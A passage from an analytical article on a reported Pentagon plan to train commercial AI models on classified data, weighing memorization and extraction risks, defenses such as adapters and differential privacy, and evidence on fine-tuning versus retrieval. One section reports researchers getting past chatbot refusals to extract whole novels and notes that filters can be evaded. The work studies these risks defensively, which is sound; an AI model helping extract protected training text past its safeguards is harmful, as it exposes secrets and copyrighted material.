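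Until then the military had kept using Claude in a war even though Hegseth had declared it a risk to national security. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Department required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it. A phase-out was sensible even if the risk was real, because a sudden removal would have disrupted operations. But the phase-out is hard to reconcile with Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable the model in the middle of a war.

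### Whether the break led to the training plan

O'Donnell's report on training with classified data appeared on 17 March, two weeks after Hegseth signed the designation. No public source shows that the break caused the plan. The Department was interested in adapting commercial models well before the dispute. All four of the July 2025 agreements, including Anthropic's, provided for refining frontier models for the Department's use.

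The break probably affected which companies would take part. O'Donnell named OpenAI and xAI, which had both just agreed to supply models for classified networks, while Anthropic, which had the longest record on those networks, was leaving.

The quarrel may also have made the Department want models that depended less on their developers' choices, but the reported plan would be an odd way to get them. Companies would do the training, which would give them another chance to shape the weights, the kind of influence Michael had warned about in his memo.

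## How much secret text could be recovered from a trained model

The new weights would keep some trace of the documents, whichever company did the training. Nobody has published an attempt to extract classified reports from a trained model, but researchers have tried to recover books, phone numbers, email addresses and patients' names. They recovered a few texts almost whole and found little trace of most others, so German's claim that the right prompting could extract any confidential file used in training is too broad.

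### What counts as memorization

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a text if its weights store that text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. Some memorized text is hard to extract, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the text is absent from the weights.

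To test for extraction, researchers usually take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, long enough to make a lucky match very unlikely. Because a model picks its tokens partly by chance, the result can differ from one try to the next. A better measure is the probability of the whole continuation:

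q = p(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀; θ) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉; θ)

If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, then q, the probability of generating all 50, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counted a passage as extracted if q was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries.

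This standard suits copyright disputes better than espionage. An operative's name may be only two or three tokens long, and one correct answer could expose the operative. But a model might guess a text that short, so researchers have to rule out guessing. They can plant invented secrets in the training data, keep similar ones out of it, and compare how the model does on the two sets.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization in bits. In simplified form, the amount that a model has stored of a text x is

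m(x) = log₂ ( p(x; θ) / p₀(x) )

where p(x; θ) is the trained model's probability for the text, and p₀(x) is the probability it would have from general patterns alone. Each stored bit doubles the chance that the model produces the text. The comparison leaves out anything a model could work out for itself, such as the answer to a sum.

### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 31 gigabytes. The 15 million pages in the earlier training example take up 40 gigabytes but would compress to much less, so in principle they could all fit.

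The original training has already used much of that space. An 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues cite was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times what it could store. They found that once the data exceed a model's capacity, the model memorizes less of each item and learns more general patterns. This protects the average web page, but a much smaller set of classified reports, added at the end of training and repeated over several passes, would not have the same protection.

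*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) made the same measurement on adapters and found that they stored 2 to 3.4 bits per added parameter. An adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model might have 40 million parameters and could hold about 10 megabytes, enough for three million eight-digit numbers. Tan and colleagues trained these adapters to store as much as possible. Ordinary training would store less, but a lack of space would not prevent a leak.

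*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimates that models store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, counting facts that a model can both recite and use in other tasks. This is closer to an intelligence agency's concern than a measure of verbatim recall, because a secret can leak without its original wording.

### Books recovered from models

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who did much of the early work, measured memorization in 2019 by planting secrets in training data. In 2021 they recovered passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one document. They later found that memorization increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the amount of matching text in the prompt, as Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) recount in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language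 Models*.

Cooper and colleagues tested how much of 200 books had been memorized by 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They tried a new passage every ten characters. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It reproduced nearly the whole Harry Potter book when given only the opening words.

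Commercial chatbots have refusals and filters that should prevent this. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. The best runs recovered 95.8% of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text in response to a plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their refusals, and GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books in the study recovered 10% or less. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

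A famous novel is a poor stand-in for a secret report, because the web is full of copies and quotations of the novel, while a source's report may exist in only one copy. But agencies also paste the same background paragraph into dozens of reports, and a model could memorize that paragraph much as it memorizes a popular book.

In March 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that commercial models, after fine-tuning on some books, could reproduce up to 85–90% of others that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models would have had to memorize those books in their original training. Cooper disputes the figure because the researchers counted matches of only five consecutive words, pooled 100 attempts for each excerpt, and gave the model a detailed summary of the excerpt each time. They also ran no control on text the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how many matches were coincidences.

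Cooper has published competing measurements, but the missing control is a real flaw. Cooper also accepts that the study's longest matches, at hundreds of words, are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out text that a model does not otherwise output. A later round of the Department's training could therefore expose secrets from an earlier one, even if the model did not output them when prompted in between.

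### Names and numbers in fine-tuning data

Noor and colleagues tested a setup closer to the Pentagon's plan. They fine-tuned four small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers. Each address or number appeared between 1 and 50 times in the data, and they trained the models on the data three times. They then gave each model the text that had come just before an address or number and checked whether the model completed it correctly.

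Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16% of the secrets that had appeared five times in its training data, 64% of those that had appeared ten times and 95% of those that had appeared twenty times. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none after ten appearances, 8% after twenty and 62% after fifty. Gemma 2 2B was trained repeatedly with the same 50 secrets to check that repetition was the cause. It revealed none of them after one appearance, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty.

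If a passage appears ten times in the training data and the model goes through the data three times, the passage shifts the model's weights 30 times in much the same direction. A passage that appears once shifts them only three times, mixed in with the shifts from all the other text. More passes through the data or larger training steps have a similar effect to more copies, so the amount of fine-tuning matters as well as the data.

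Tan and colleagues measured how much of a secret a model retains at each level of repetition. They planted random eight-digit numbers in a small model's training data and again trained it for three passes. An eight-digit number contains 26.4 bits of information, so a model that has stored m of those bits has roughly a 2^−(26.4 − m) chance of giving the right number.

| Copies in the training data | Bits stored, on average | Rough chance of the right answer |
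|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

If a number appeared once in the training data, the model is about 23 times as likely to produce it as a blind guess would be. The model still produces it far too rarely for a user to find it by asking.

It is harder to predict what a model will memorize from real documents. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital and tried to recover people's names. In a test on one model, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when each training step was about ten times as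 large. Szep and colleagues suspect that a name's context and its usefulness to the task matter more than its frequency. An agency therefore can't tell which operatives' names are most likely to leak just by counting how often each one appears.

Their figures also show why models should be tested before fine-tuning as a control. Given the text before each name, Gemma 3 12B produced the right name 40 times after fine-tuning, compared with 51 times before it had seen any of the records. Many of these correct answers were presumably guesses at common names. Fine-tuning did not consistently make names easier to recover from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, although larger models reproduced more names overall. The Pentagon would probably use much larger models than any in these fine-tuning studies, and nobody has shown how the results would apply to them.

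### From a rare answer to an expected disclosure

Even a very rare answer can matter when many people use the same model. Suppose that one query in a million reveals a given secret, and that 100,000 users ask ten questions each. The expected number of disclosures is

1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1

and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If users ask ten questions a day, this is the risk from a single day's use. If the model has stored 1,000 such secrets, all equally likely to come out, the expected number is 1,000.

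Users can differ greatly from the average in how likely they are to recover secret text. An employee asking about travel forms is unlikely to see an operative's name, but a disloyal employee can look for prompts that make it more likely. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) relates the number of tries to the chance of success. If a prompt works once in 1,000 tries, a user needs 693 tries for an even chance and about 2,300 for a 90% chance. A limit on queries would slow this down, and someone reviewing the logs might notice it.

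A disclosure also does less harm if nobody recognizes it. Models generate false names and numbers, so a user who gets one right answer among four million wrong ones can't tell which it is. If one answer in six were right, it would probably come up more often than any other, and the user could identify it by asking repeatedly. A text that appears often in the training data is therefore much more dangerous than one that appears once.

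### Keeping secrets in separate parts

The strongest protection is a separate model for each compartment, since no prompt can extract a report that the model never learned from. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that training five versions of a model from scratch takes five times as much compute as training one. Fine-tuning takes less. At six hours each, as in the earlier example, fine-tuning models for ten compartments would take two and a half days on 512 chips, but fine-tuning one for each of the 1,023 combinations of those compartments would take more than eight months.

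Adapters avoid most of this cost. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024), a project from MIT with a co-author in the US Space Force, proposed training one adapter on each collection of data and connecting only those that match the user's permissions. Ten compartments then need ten adapters. The paper calls this provably secure because the weights a user can reach were trained only on permitted data. The proof assumes that someone sorted the documents correctly and that the software connects the right adapters.

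It is harder to combine adapters so that the model can answer a question that draws on two compartments. When Alabdulkareem and colleagues had a model turn questions into searches across two or three databases, existing ways of combining adapters did badly. One of their own methods runs the model separately with each adapter and keeps the highest score for every possible next token. This works best when each part of an answer comes from a single database. It would be less suited to an analyst who has to combine a Gulf report and a China report to reach a conclusion that neither supports alone.

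Tests of simpler arrangements show that withholding an adapter also withholds what it learned. In *AdapterSwap* (2024), Llama 2 had a perplexity of 2.4 on restricted text when the right adapter was available and 15.2 when it was not. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so a lower figure means better predictions. In *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues tested three adapter-based designs on five public datasets and proposed a measure called access advantage, which an agency could use to check how well a system keeps users to the data they are allowed to see.

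*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes another design, which runs an adapter for every request but sends requests without a valid key to one with extra defenses against leaks. The system adds at most 1.34% to the model's parameters. Unauthorized users can extract substantially less personal information, but still some, so this protects the data less well than leaving the restricted adapter out altogether.

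An agency could also build the separation into the model. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model made of parts, each trained by a different organization on its own data. The organizations don't have to pool their data, which would suit agencies that refuse to send each other their files. The operator can choose which parts to use for each user, and can remove a part later if the right to use its data expires.

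Roland and colleagues instead added a module for each sensitive subject during a model's original training. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off left a model that performed much like one that had never seen the subject. Several modules could also work together without the loss in performance that came from combining adapters.

Zhang and colleagues argued that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from general ability without harming the model. Roland and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for broad subjects such as virology. But a model that has become worse at virology may still contain a particular name. Roland and colleagues' method would also put classified text into a model's original training, which is a far larger job than fine-tuning, and nobody has reported a plan to do that.

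### Storing less in the first place

An agency could remove names before training by replacing each with a label such as "Source A". This is cheap, but software will miss some. Suppose that it catches 99% of mentions and that an operative's name appears in 50 places. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one mention survives is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Usually only one copy would survive, though, and a single copy is much harder to extract than 50. Removing duplicate paragraphs helps in the same way. But a description can identify someone as surely as a name. If only one welder at a shipyard had access to a certain pump, removing the welder's name from a report on the pump would not protect the welder. If the agency also removes the dates, places and job titles, it may remove what the analysts wanted the model to learn.

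The training method also matters. When Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, the model stored none of the planted secrets, because it almost never produced one by chance and so almost never earned a reward for one. It did store answers that it often produced, so an agency would still have to keep names out of the answers it rewards.

Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee for individual records. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

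P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

When ε and δ are small, training is almost equally likely to produce a particular model with or without a given report. To achieve this, the training program limits how far each report can move the weights and adds random noise to every step.

Noor and colleagues trained models with differential privacy, using ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, and recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times in the training data. Limiting each record's influence without adding noise was unreliable, and for Gemma 3 it raised the share of secrets recovered at 50 copies from 62% to 83%. Differential privacy also reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and Gemma 2's fell from 87% to 74%. Guessing would score about 33%.

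Zero in 9,600 is a good result, but even if every attempt were independent, it would only rule out leak rates above about one in 3,200. It can't show that a leak is rarer than one in a million. The formula doesn't show this either. For an eight-digit number in a single record, a guess succeeds once in 90 million tries. With e⁵ ≈ 148, the upper limit on the chance that the trained model gives the number is

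148 / 90,000,000 + 0.00001 ≈ 1 in 86,000

The true chance is probably much lower, but the mathematics guarantees only this limit. If the same name appears in 50 records, the limit becomes too loose to be useful.

Differential privacy also lets a model learn what many records have in common, and an agency may need to hide that too. If 10,000 reports concern a secret submarine, the model can learn that the submarine exists without depending on any one report. Alabdulkareem and colleagues chose separate adapters partly because they wanted to protect everything a model could learn from a restricted collection.

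Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start. It is less useful than comparable models without that protection. The privacy covers only the original training data, so it would not protect secrets that an agency added later through ordinary training. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without added noise, they recovered 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times.

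### Repairs after training

Unlearning means further training to make a model less likely to produce certain text. Szep and colleagues tested it on hospital names, along with a related method that rewards the model for masking names. Both methods generally offered a steadier balance between privacy and usefulness than differential privacy, which was hard to tune but did better in some tests. Both started from a set of known names, so an agency would first have to identify what it wanted the model to forget.

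Unlearning may hide information without removing it. Roland and colleagues used one unlearning method to suppress subjects such as virology, then recovered most of what the model had lost by fine-tuning it on 512 short samples of text from each subject. Someone who obtained the model's weights could retrain it this way, though an ordinary user of a classified network could not.

Output filters have a similar limit, because they screen a model's answers without changing its weights. A filter against leaked names also needs a list of the names, which becomes one more secret to protect. The books recovered from commercial chatbots show that users can get past such safeguards. Filters are still worth having against accidental disclosures.

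### What happens when the markings are wrong

Separate models and adapters protect a secret only if someone has put the document in the right collection. If 1% of 15 million pages carry the wrong marking, 150,000 pages may end up in the wrong collection. Differential privacy depends less on markings because the training program adds the same noise to everything. Officials still need markings to decide which network may hold the model.

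Roland and colleagues tested training with half of the data unlabeled. With their modules switched off, the model was as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Separate models and adapters reached 85%, because the unlabeled documents went into the part that everyone shared. Modules therefore leaked less when labels were missing, but they still leaked a good deal. The test didn't cover wrong labels, which could be worse because they would send a secret to the wrong users.

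The Department hopes its AI pilot program will improve the markings. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the program in a memo of 5 October 2026, with a small first deployment to begin within six months, according to Lawrence. The program will use the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the Department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. The Department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

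Feinberg's stated aims are to correct wrong classifications and free data from separate systems. Lawrence's account does not mention training models. Better classification markings would still help with retrieval and almost every remedy described here.

The Department did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use. The AI researcher Josh Wallin told Lawrence that automation could correct human mistakes but might also misclassify information faster. He questioned how short the pilot seemed to be, and warned that an adversary could combine separately declassified facts to work out a secret. Automated errors may also be harder to contain than one official's, because software that misapplies a rule could repeat the mistake across millions of pages.

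### What a thief could learn from the weights

Everything so far assumes that users reach the model through the Department's software. Someone who stole the weights would face no query limits, logs or filters, and could retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. An adapter would be easier to smuggle out than a whole model, since one with 40 million parameters takes up only about 80 megabytes. The thief would also need the weights of the commercial model that the adapter modifies, which the company keeps secret unless the model is open-weight.

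A thief with the full weights could calculate the probability of any passage directly, in one pass through the model, as Cooper and colleagues did with book passages, rather than wait for the model to produce a rare answer. This makes faint traces more useful. A factor of 23 doesn't help someone guessing among 90 million numbers, but a foreign intelligence service might have only five suspects. If one name were 23 times as probable as it would have been without the secret reports, and the other four were unchanged, that would be strong evidence. The service would have to allow for some names being more common, which it could do by comparing the stolen model with the original.

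The weights can also reveal what kind of documents a model was trained on. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning, then searched a large public collection for text that would have changed the weights in a similar way. In a test on a model that sorted news stories, a new model trained on the text found this way reached 80% accuracy, against 65% with randomly chosen text and 88% with the real training data. The search recovered similar public documents rather than the originals. But if the closest matches to a stolen military model were articles about the cooling pumps of one class of submarine, the thief would learn what the agency was studying.

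If someone stole the model, the agency could not recall the copy or limit who used it, and better extraction methods might reveal more of the training text years later. Since no test can show that a given report left no trace in the model, the agency would have to treat everything in the training set as possibly exposed and prioritize the people named in it most often.

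## Whether training on classified data beats looking it up

The risks of training are worth taking only if a trained model does better work. The official who described the plan to O'Donnell expected training to make models more accurate at certain tasks, but neither the official nor the Department has published any figures. Since an agency can use retrieval without training anything, the number to look for is what training adds on top of retrieval:

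G = A(both) − A(retrieval alone)

where A is the share of tasks done correctly. If G is zero, the agency takes on the risk of leaks for nothing, even if the trained model easily beats an untrained one that has no documents to consult.

### Facts, skills and style

Training might give a model new facts, new skills or a new style of writing, and the case for using classified data differs for each.

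Many of the facts an analyst needs change quickly. The number of US warships in the Persian Gulf, German's example, can change in a day. Suppose an agency retrains its model every T days, and that facts go out of date at random after an average of τ days. Averaged over the time between trainings, the share of learned facts that are still true is

s = (τ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

With monthly training, this gives 96% for facts that last a year on average and 3% for facts that last a day. Testing and approving each new version would lower both figures. A retrieval system can use a report that arrived an hour ago. Training can keep up with slow-changing facts, such as the layout of a shipyard, but those are also easy to look up.

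Reading a radar image is more of a skill. In many satellite radar images a moving ship appears in the wrong place, to one side of its own wake, because its motion changes the frequency of the echo. The size of the shift is

d = R × v / V

where R is the distance to the satellite, v is the ship's speed along the radar's line of sight, and V is the satellite's speed. At 800 kilometers, a ship moving at 5 meters per second appears about 530 meters from its true position if the satellite travels at 7,500 meters per second. An analyst can paste the formula into a prompt, and a general model will do the sum. But the model first has to recognize which bright smudge is the ship and which faint streak is the wake, and a written passage is little help with that. People learn it from many labeled examples, which is also how training works.

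The Decoder says the Department's first trial will use unclassified data. If the trial uses satellite images, it could test for such a skill. The Department has published no results.

Judging a source depends partly on facts that software can put in the prompt, such as how many of the source's last 20 reports proved right. It also depends on recognizing when a report sounds invented, which is harder to put into words. Training on old reports since proved true or false might teach a model some of this, but nobody has published a test of it.

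Style is the easiest of the three to teach. German writes that a model trained on a company's files could speak the company's language fluently. But an agency could get much of the same effect by training on invented reports or putting a few well-written ones in the prompt, so style is a weak reason to train on real secrets. Skills are a better reason, but most published comparisons have tested factual knowledge.

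### What direct comparisons have found

Early results favored retrieval over training. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on 910 multiple-choice questions about American news too recent for the models to have learned. Mistral 7B answered 48% correctly on its own, 50% after training on the relevant Wikipedia text, and 88% with retrieval. Llama 2 fell from 35% to 22% after training, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

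Training worked better when the researchers used GPT-4 to rewrite each passage ten times. That raised Mistral's score to 59%, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of rewrites for all three models. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize a sentence without being able to use the information in it, and that seeing a fact in many forms helps. But Mistral scored slightly lower with both this training and retrieval than with retrieval alone. The test also suited retrieval, because the search only had to find the single passage each question came from.

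*Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with 117 news articles and 468 questions. Training Llama 2 on the articles as written helped a little, and training it on varied rewrites of them helped much more. Retrieving the best-matching article worked almost as well as giving the model the right one. Accuracy fell sharply when the search returned five short passages instead of a whole article, so a poorly designed search can make training look better than it is.

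Training can also beat retrieval if the model is trained on questions and answers instead of just documents. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024. Mistral 7B scored 28% on its own, 32% after training on the documents alone, 65% with retrieval and 81% after supervised fine-tuning on practice questions. However, the practice and test questions were based on the same short passages, so many test questions were probably close to the practice ones, even though a different AI model wrote each set. An agency usually can't predict the questions it will need answered that closely.

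A newer method does better without that advantage. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI models rewrite documents in many ways and write practice questions with explained answers, then trained 8-billion-parameter models on the mixture. They tested two models on each of three collections, which held fictional stories, medical records and company financial documents. Training alone beat retrieval in five of the six cases, usually by a small margin. Combining training with retrieval beat retrieval alone in all six, by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

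A medical exam comes closer to testing a skill. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) gave 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to Gemma 3 4B and to MedGemma 4B, a version trained on medical data. Gemma scored 46.4% and MedGemma 53.3%. Retrieval made no statistically significant difference to either score. Buskila suggests that the questions mostly require reasoning from symptoms to a diagnosis, which a retrieved passage may not help with. But the passages were explanations written for a different exam, and a model this small may have trouble using them. MedGemma was also trained on medical images, but the test used only text.

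The table gives G, in percentage points, for the studies that tried training and retrieval together. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Study | Test and model | Training alone | Retrieval alone | Both | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | News, Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 87.5 | 83.0 | −4.5 |
| Ovadia and colleagues | News, Llama 2 7B | 39.2 | 58.5 | 52.0 | −6.5 |
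| Buskila | Medical exam, Gemma 3 4B | 53.3 | 47.3 | 51.4 | +4.1 |
| Han and colleagues | Stories, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 65.3 | 69.7 | +4.4 |
| Han and colleagues | Medical records, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2 | 70.0 | 80.3 | +10.3 |
| Han and colleagues | Finance, Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6 | 48.0 | 54.3 | +6.3 |
| Han and colleagues | Finance, Qwen3 8B | 55.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 | +1.4 |

The official's claim is therefore plausible. With good methods, training can add to the benefits of retrieval, at least in small models. The Department would probably use larger models, which may gain less because they are better at using what they read, or more because they learn more from each document.

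The gains also require much more computing. Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 100 times as much rewritten text as original text to match retrieval on the stories. For the earlier example of 10 billion tokens, that would be a trillion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on them would take 24 days on 512 H100 chips, and writing them with a model of the same size would take at least another eight days. The Department could afford this, but training on the original text alone would take only six hours.

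The security risk may matter more. A hundred rewrites of a report that names an operative could repeat the name a hundred times, and repetition makes a secret much easier to extract. Han and colleagues also found in early experiments that accuracy fell if the training text left out details such as a document's title or the company it was about. For an intelligence report, the equivalent detail might be the source of the information, which can be more sensitive than the information itself.

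### Putting whole documents in the prompt

Retrieval works least well on questions that depend on several documents, like the welder's complaint and the older report about a submarine's cooling system. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested it on questions that each needed two to four facts from different news articles. The search's top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

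This supports the worry that a search will miss connections between reports. But the researchers used a basic search that ran once per question. A model that could read the first results and search again might find the second report. The researchers also didn't train any models, so their results can't show whether a trained model would have found the connections that the search missed.

They tested another remedy, giving the model whole documents. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, and some models now accept hundreds of pages. In one test, each question was about one of 11 research papers. On the questions that had an answer, five leading models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 out of 1 with all the papers in the prompt, and between 0.51 and 0.57 with the best form of retrieval from the same papers. Only 38 questions had an answer, but all five models did better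 with whole documents, as did three open-weight models in a larger test.

The longest prompts in the study held a million characters, or about 400 pages. That might cover everything an agency has on one ship, but an archive of 15 million pages would fill nearly 40,000 such prompts. Long prompts also take a lot of computing, because part of it grows with the square of the prompt's length. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) recommends long prompts when the evidence is spread evenly across documents, and retrieval when only a few passages matter. An agency could combine the two by searching for the right 400 pages and putting them all in the prompt.

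Long prompts weaken the case for training, and they preserve need-to-know restrictions because the software can check the user's permissions before it adds each document. Training keeps an advantage when the relevant clues are scattered across thousands of files, too many to fit in even a long prompt.

### Models already tuned for military work

The most detailed public results for a military model come from the company that built it. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, describe a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b that is small enough to run on a good laptop. EdgeRunner AI trained it on 1.6 million questions and answers that AI models had written from military documents and websites. The company then compared it with GPT-5, at the time one of OpenAI's best models, on four test sets of its own. Another AI model graded the answers. With both models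 at their medium setting for reasoning effort, the results were:

| Test set | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 27% fewer | No |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more | No |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | No |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Yes |

FitzGerald and colleagues count the three results that were not significant as ties and conclude that their model, EdgeRunner, matches GPT-5 on military tasks. The smaller tests don't support that conclusion, because they could have missed a large difference. On the cyber questions, the margin of uncertainty was larger than the 39% gap. At the highest reasoning setting, EdgeRunner was significantly better on two of the test sets and significantly worse on the medical set.

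The tests may also favor EdgeRunner, because AI helped produce three of the four question sets through much the same process that produced the training data. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth set, on cyber, from scratch. The company removed overlapping questions and had three Army officers check the sets. It keeps the questions secret for national security reasons but offers to let US military members and civil servants audit them. It also withholds the scores, so "27% fewer errors" could mean the error rate fell from 10% to about 7% or from 40% to about 29%.

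The company reports no test with retrieval, which is the biggest gap for the Department's decision. GPT-5 might have done much better on the medical questions with an Army medical manual to consult. The main military results also leave out the original gpt-oss-20b, so readers can't tell from them how much the training added. Still, such a small model coming close to GPT-5 is impressive, and one that runs without a network would be useful where communications fail.

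*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes its method in more detail. The team, from two South Korean universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems, trained Qwen3 8B on about 107 million tokens of public US military publications, then on 255,000 questions and answers based on those publications and ten years of defense news. Their test has 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice ones, all from passages kept out of the training data. They report strong results on defense questions and competitive general ability. Keeping the passages separate was a good precaution, but the same process produced the training and test questions, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the type of question.

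The French study *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) reports that adapting Mistral 7B to defense improved its knowledge and performance on defense tasks without reducing its general ability. The US Army's earlier model, TRACLM, was trained on unclassified text, and its developers tested it on a set of military tasks called MilBench. Scale AI, which prepares training data, announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3, in November 2024. The company said it had trained the model on military doctrine and the law of armed conflict, but that doesn't show whether it works better than the ordinary Llama 3.

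*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and found severe weaknesses. According to the paper, earlier tests missed these partly because they assumed perfect information. Training on classified data might correct some of the weaknesses, but so might better information or a better general model.

The models whose training data is public learned from doctrine, manuals and news. Doctrine is written guidance that changes slowly, while raw intelligence is fragmentary and often wrong. Success with doctrine is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn to analyze intelligence reports.

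### Whether a specialized model goes out of date

Newer general models can also outperform a specialized model. OpenAI has released stronger models since FitzGerald and colleagues made their comparison with GPT-5. If a new general model with retrieval beats one trained on classified data a year earlier, the agency has spent money and taken a security risk for a short-lived advantage.

The results from Han and colleagues allow a small test of this objection, because they include two models of the same size released nine months apart, Llama 3.1 (July 2024) and Qwen3 (April 2025). With retrieval for both, Qwen3 before training beat Llama 3.1 after training on the financial questions, by 58.8% to 54.3%. On the stories they were almost level, with Qwen3 at 69.2% and Llama 3.1 at 69.7%. On the medical records Llama 3.1 was well ahead, by 80.3% to 73.7%. Nine months of general progress therefore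 helped more than training in one test, almost as much in another and clearly less in the third. The financial result is the least reliable, because there were only 150 questions and another Qwen model graded the answers.

Supporters of training can reply that the agency would keep its data and train each new model on it. Han and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same rewritten documents. On the stories, adding training to retrieval raised both models' scores by 4.4 points. On the financial questions, it raised Llama's score by 6.3 points but Qwen's by only 1.4. The data can therefore be reused. The benefit may shrink as the base model improves, but two small models from different companies are weak evidence for that trend.

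The right training settings may not carry over to a new model as easily. FitzGerald and colleagues carried out more than 40 full training runs. In two runs that differed only in the size of the training steps, the model trained with steps ten times larger made about 4.6 times as many errors on the infantry questions. An agency with its documents ready would still have to check such settings for every new model.

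A retrieval library works with a new model as soon as officials approve the model, but the answers don't always improve. In the test with 11 research papers, GPT-5.5 scored 0.67 and the older GPT-5 scored 0.61 when both had the full papers. With the best retrieval, GPT-5.5 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.55. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense, since even a better model can't use a passage the search didn't find.

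### A test that would settle the question

The Department could compare training with retrieval by running an experiment like Buskila's. The experiment would test four versions of the same base model: the original, one with retrieval, one with further training, and one with both. The training set and the retrieval library would contain the same reports, up to a cutoff date. The test cases would come from later events, so the answers would not be in any version's training data or library.

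The test cases need checkable outcomes, such as whether a frigate sailed or which ship appears in a radar image. For questions about changing facts, the Department should update the library and retrain the model as often as it realistically could in normal use, because otherwise the test wouldn't show retrieval's main advantage. Analysts with the same clearances would use every version, each on different cases and in random order. Neither they nor the people scoring their work should know which version the analysts used.

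Small differences need many cases. If two versions give different results, one right and one wrong, on a share D of the cases, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ is about

n ≈ 7.85 × D / δ²

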